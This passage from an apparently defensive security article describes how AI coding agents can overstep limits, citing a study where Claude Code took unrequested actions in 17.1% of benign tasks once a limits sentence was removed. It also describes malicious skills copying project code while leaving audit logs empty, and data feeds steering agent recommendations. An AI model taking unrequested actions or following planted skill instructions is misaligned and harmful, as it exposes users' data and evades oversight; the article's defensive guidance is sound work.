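Approval prompts work best when they are rare. A product could let the agent edit project files freely but ask before it spends money, publishes something, sends data to a new recipient or changes an account. The prompt should specify what will be sent and where, because a marketer, for example, can't tell from "run setup script" whether to approve it.

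Many products don't offer this middle option. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. The researchers propose holding an agent's changes in a staging area, where people can inspect and undo them. That would work well for files, but people can't take back a password that an agent has already sent.

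Telling the agent exactly what it may do seems to help with a different problem, which is agents taking unrequested actions during benign tasks. In another study that Rashidi cites, removing the sentence that defined the task's limits raised the rate at which Claude Code took such actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The sentence is worth including, but a malicious page could include its own statement of what the agent may do.

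### Monitoring outgoing traffic

Monitoring can detect a theft that the other controls missed. Unit 42 recommends investigating any outside connection that a skill makes but its documentation doesn't mention. This should expose a hidden line of code that contacts an unfamiliar server. It wouldn't have exposed money-radar, which openly instructed the agent to contact its publisher's website, or AIR's first page request.

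Activity logs can also miss what a skill does. In a test by the security company Mitiga, described by Li and colleagues, a skill posing as a testing tool copied out a project's entire code in four user interactions and left the audit log empty. Li and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs a reference for what each skill should read and contact, which the specification doesn't require anyone to supply.

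One alternative is to learn what is normal from past runs. Rashidi reports that a system called Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of successful injections in two benchmarks and let 95.1% of benign runs proceed. At that rate, someone who ran 20 legitimate tasks a day would have about one interrupted daily. A newly installed skill also has no past runs to learn from.

Ordinary network monitoring records the destination, time and amount of data, but not the contents of an encrypted connection. These records are more informative when linked to the program that made the request. A setup script that opens a password file and then contacts a new server, for example, deserves immediate attention. Datadog, which sells such monitoring, wants the records to show what ran, what it accessed, where it connected and which passwords or tokens now need replacing. With this information, a company can replace stolen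 tokens quickly even if the alarm comes after the theft.

### The restrictions applied to four cases

The table below is based on how the restrictions work, because no published test appears to cover all of them in these cases. Rashidi found that none of the surveyed papers compared sandboxes with permission systems on the same benchmark.

| Restriction | Author's documentation site | Paste site | Package registry | Remote data feed |
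|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist written by the skill's author | Admits the site | Admits it if listed | Admits every release | Admits the feed |
| Allowlist written by the user or employer | Blocks the site unless a reviewer accepts it | Blocks it at little cost | Usually admits the registry, including bad releases | Blocks the feed, so the skill fails |
| Proxy with approved copies | Agent gets the reviewed page | Agent gets the reviewed page or nothing | Agent gets the reviewed release | Agent gets old data |
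| Untrusted label that the product enforces | Requires approval for what the page requests | Same, if the agent reads the page | Little effect, as the model rarely sees the code | No effect on false figures |
| Ban on unapproved downloaded code | Stops the installer | Stops the script if the agent runs it | Stops the new release | No effect |
| Sandbox | Limits the damage | Limits it only if the agent runs the script | Limits the damage | No effect |
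| Approval for consequential actions | User may notice an odd request | User may notice an odd request | Update looks routine, but a later transfer may not | Helps only if the agent buys or signs up itself |
| Outbound monitoring | May flag a later theft | Flags an unusual destination | May flag a later theft | Sees only expected traffic |

Paste sites should be the easiest to restrict, because few skills have a good reason to use one. But in ClawHavoc, many users copied the command into their own terminal, where the agent's sandbox had no effect. Restrictions on the agent therefore can't replace the habit of refusing to paste commands from an unfamiliar page.

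The data feed is the hardest to restrict. Suppose money-radar had run in a strict sandbox with no access to passwords and no ability to install software. It fetched its product list with a shell command, so Claude Code's sandbox would have prompted the user to allow access to the publisher's website, and a user who wanted to compare brokers would naturally have agreed. The publisher could then have changed the agent's recommendations without the agent breaking any rules.

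An approved copy would stop the publisher from changing the recommendations later, but the original referral links would remain and the prices would go out of date. It would be more useful to show the user who supplied the data and whether that supplier earns a commission, and to check the important figures against an independent source. If the agent can place orders itself, a spending limit would cap the loss.

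### The cost to honest skills

About half of all skills mention an outside address or package, so strict rules would interfere with much legitimate work. The programming skill that a scan on skills.sh flagged for reading live documentation gets it from GitHub, where anyone can publish. To use that skill, an employer must allow all of GitHub, filter individual addresses, or maintain its own copy of documentation that changes often. An employer that banned unapproved code would also have to review every package its staff used.

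Sandboxes also break some legitimate tools. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from inside it, even to an approved host. Users can exempt a command from the sandbox, but it then runs with their full access. If they exempt every command that fails, the sandbox will eventually restrict only programs that already worked within its limits. Similarly, Li and colleagues say that tight file restrictions would make a skill useless if it processes documents across many folders.

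Some restrictions would inconvenience few people, such as blocking an internal address from which programs on a cloud server can often obtain passwords. PromptArmor found 1,127 skills that refer to this address. A landing-page or formatting skill does not need it. Claude Code's sandbox already blocks hostnames that lead to it, and other products could do the same.

A reasonable approach is to start each skill with no network access and add hosts when it turns out to need them. A skill that summarises local files would work just as well without network access.

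### Where to start

The lists put first the measures that limit the damage even if a page has already misled the model.

For an individual:

1. Keep passwords, private keys and work accounts out of the agent's reach.
2. Turn on the sandbox, refuse unlisted hosts by default, and set a separate rule for web pages.
3. Read the skills in a downloaded project before trusting it, and never paste commands from a setup page that you can't verify.
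4. Require approval for payments, messages and uploads, and check financial or medical advice against a second source.

For an organisation:

1. Run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine with no outgoing connections except those on a list that the skill's author didn't write.
2. Give each task its own short-lived, narrow credentials.
3. Turn off dynamic context commands and retries outside the sandbox.
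4. Supply packages and documentation from reviewed internal copies.
5. Require a person's approval for consequential actions, and keep enough network and program records to work out what a bad skill did.
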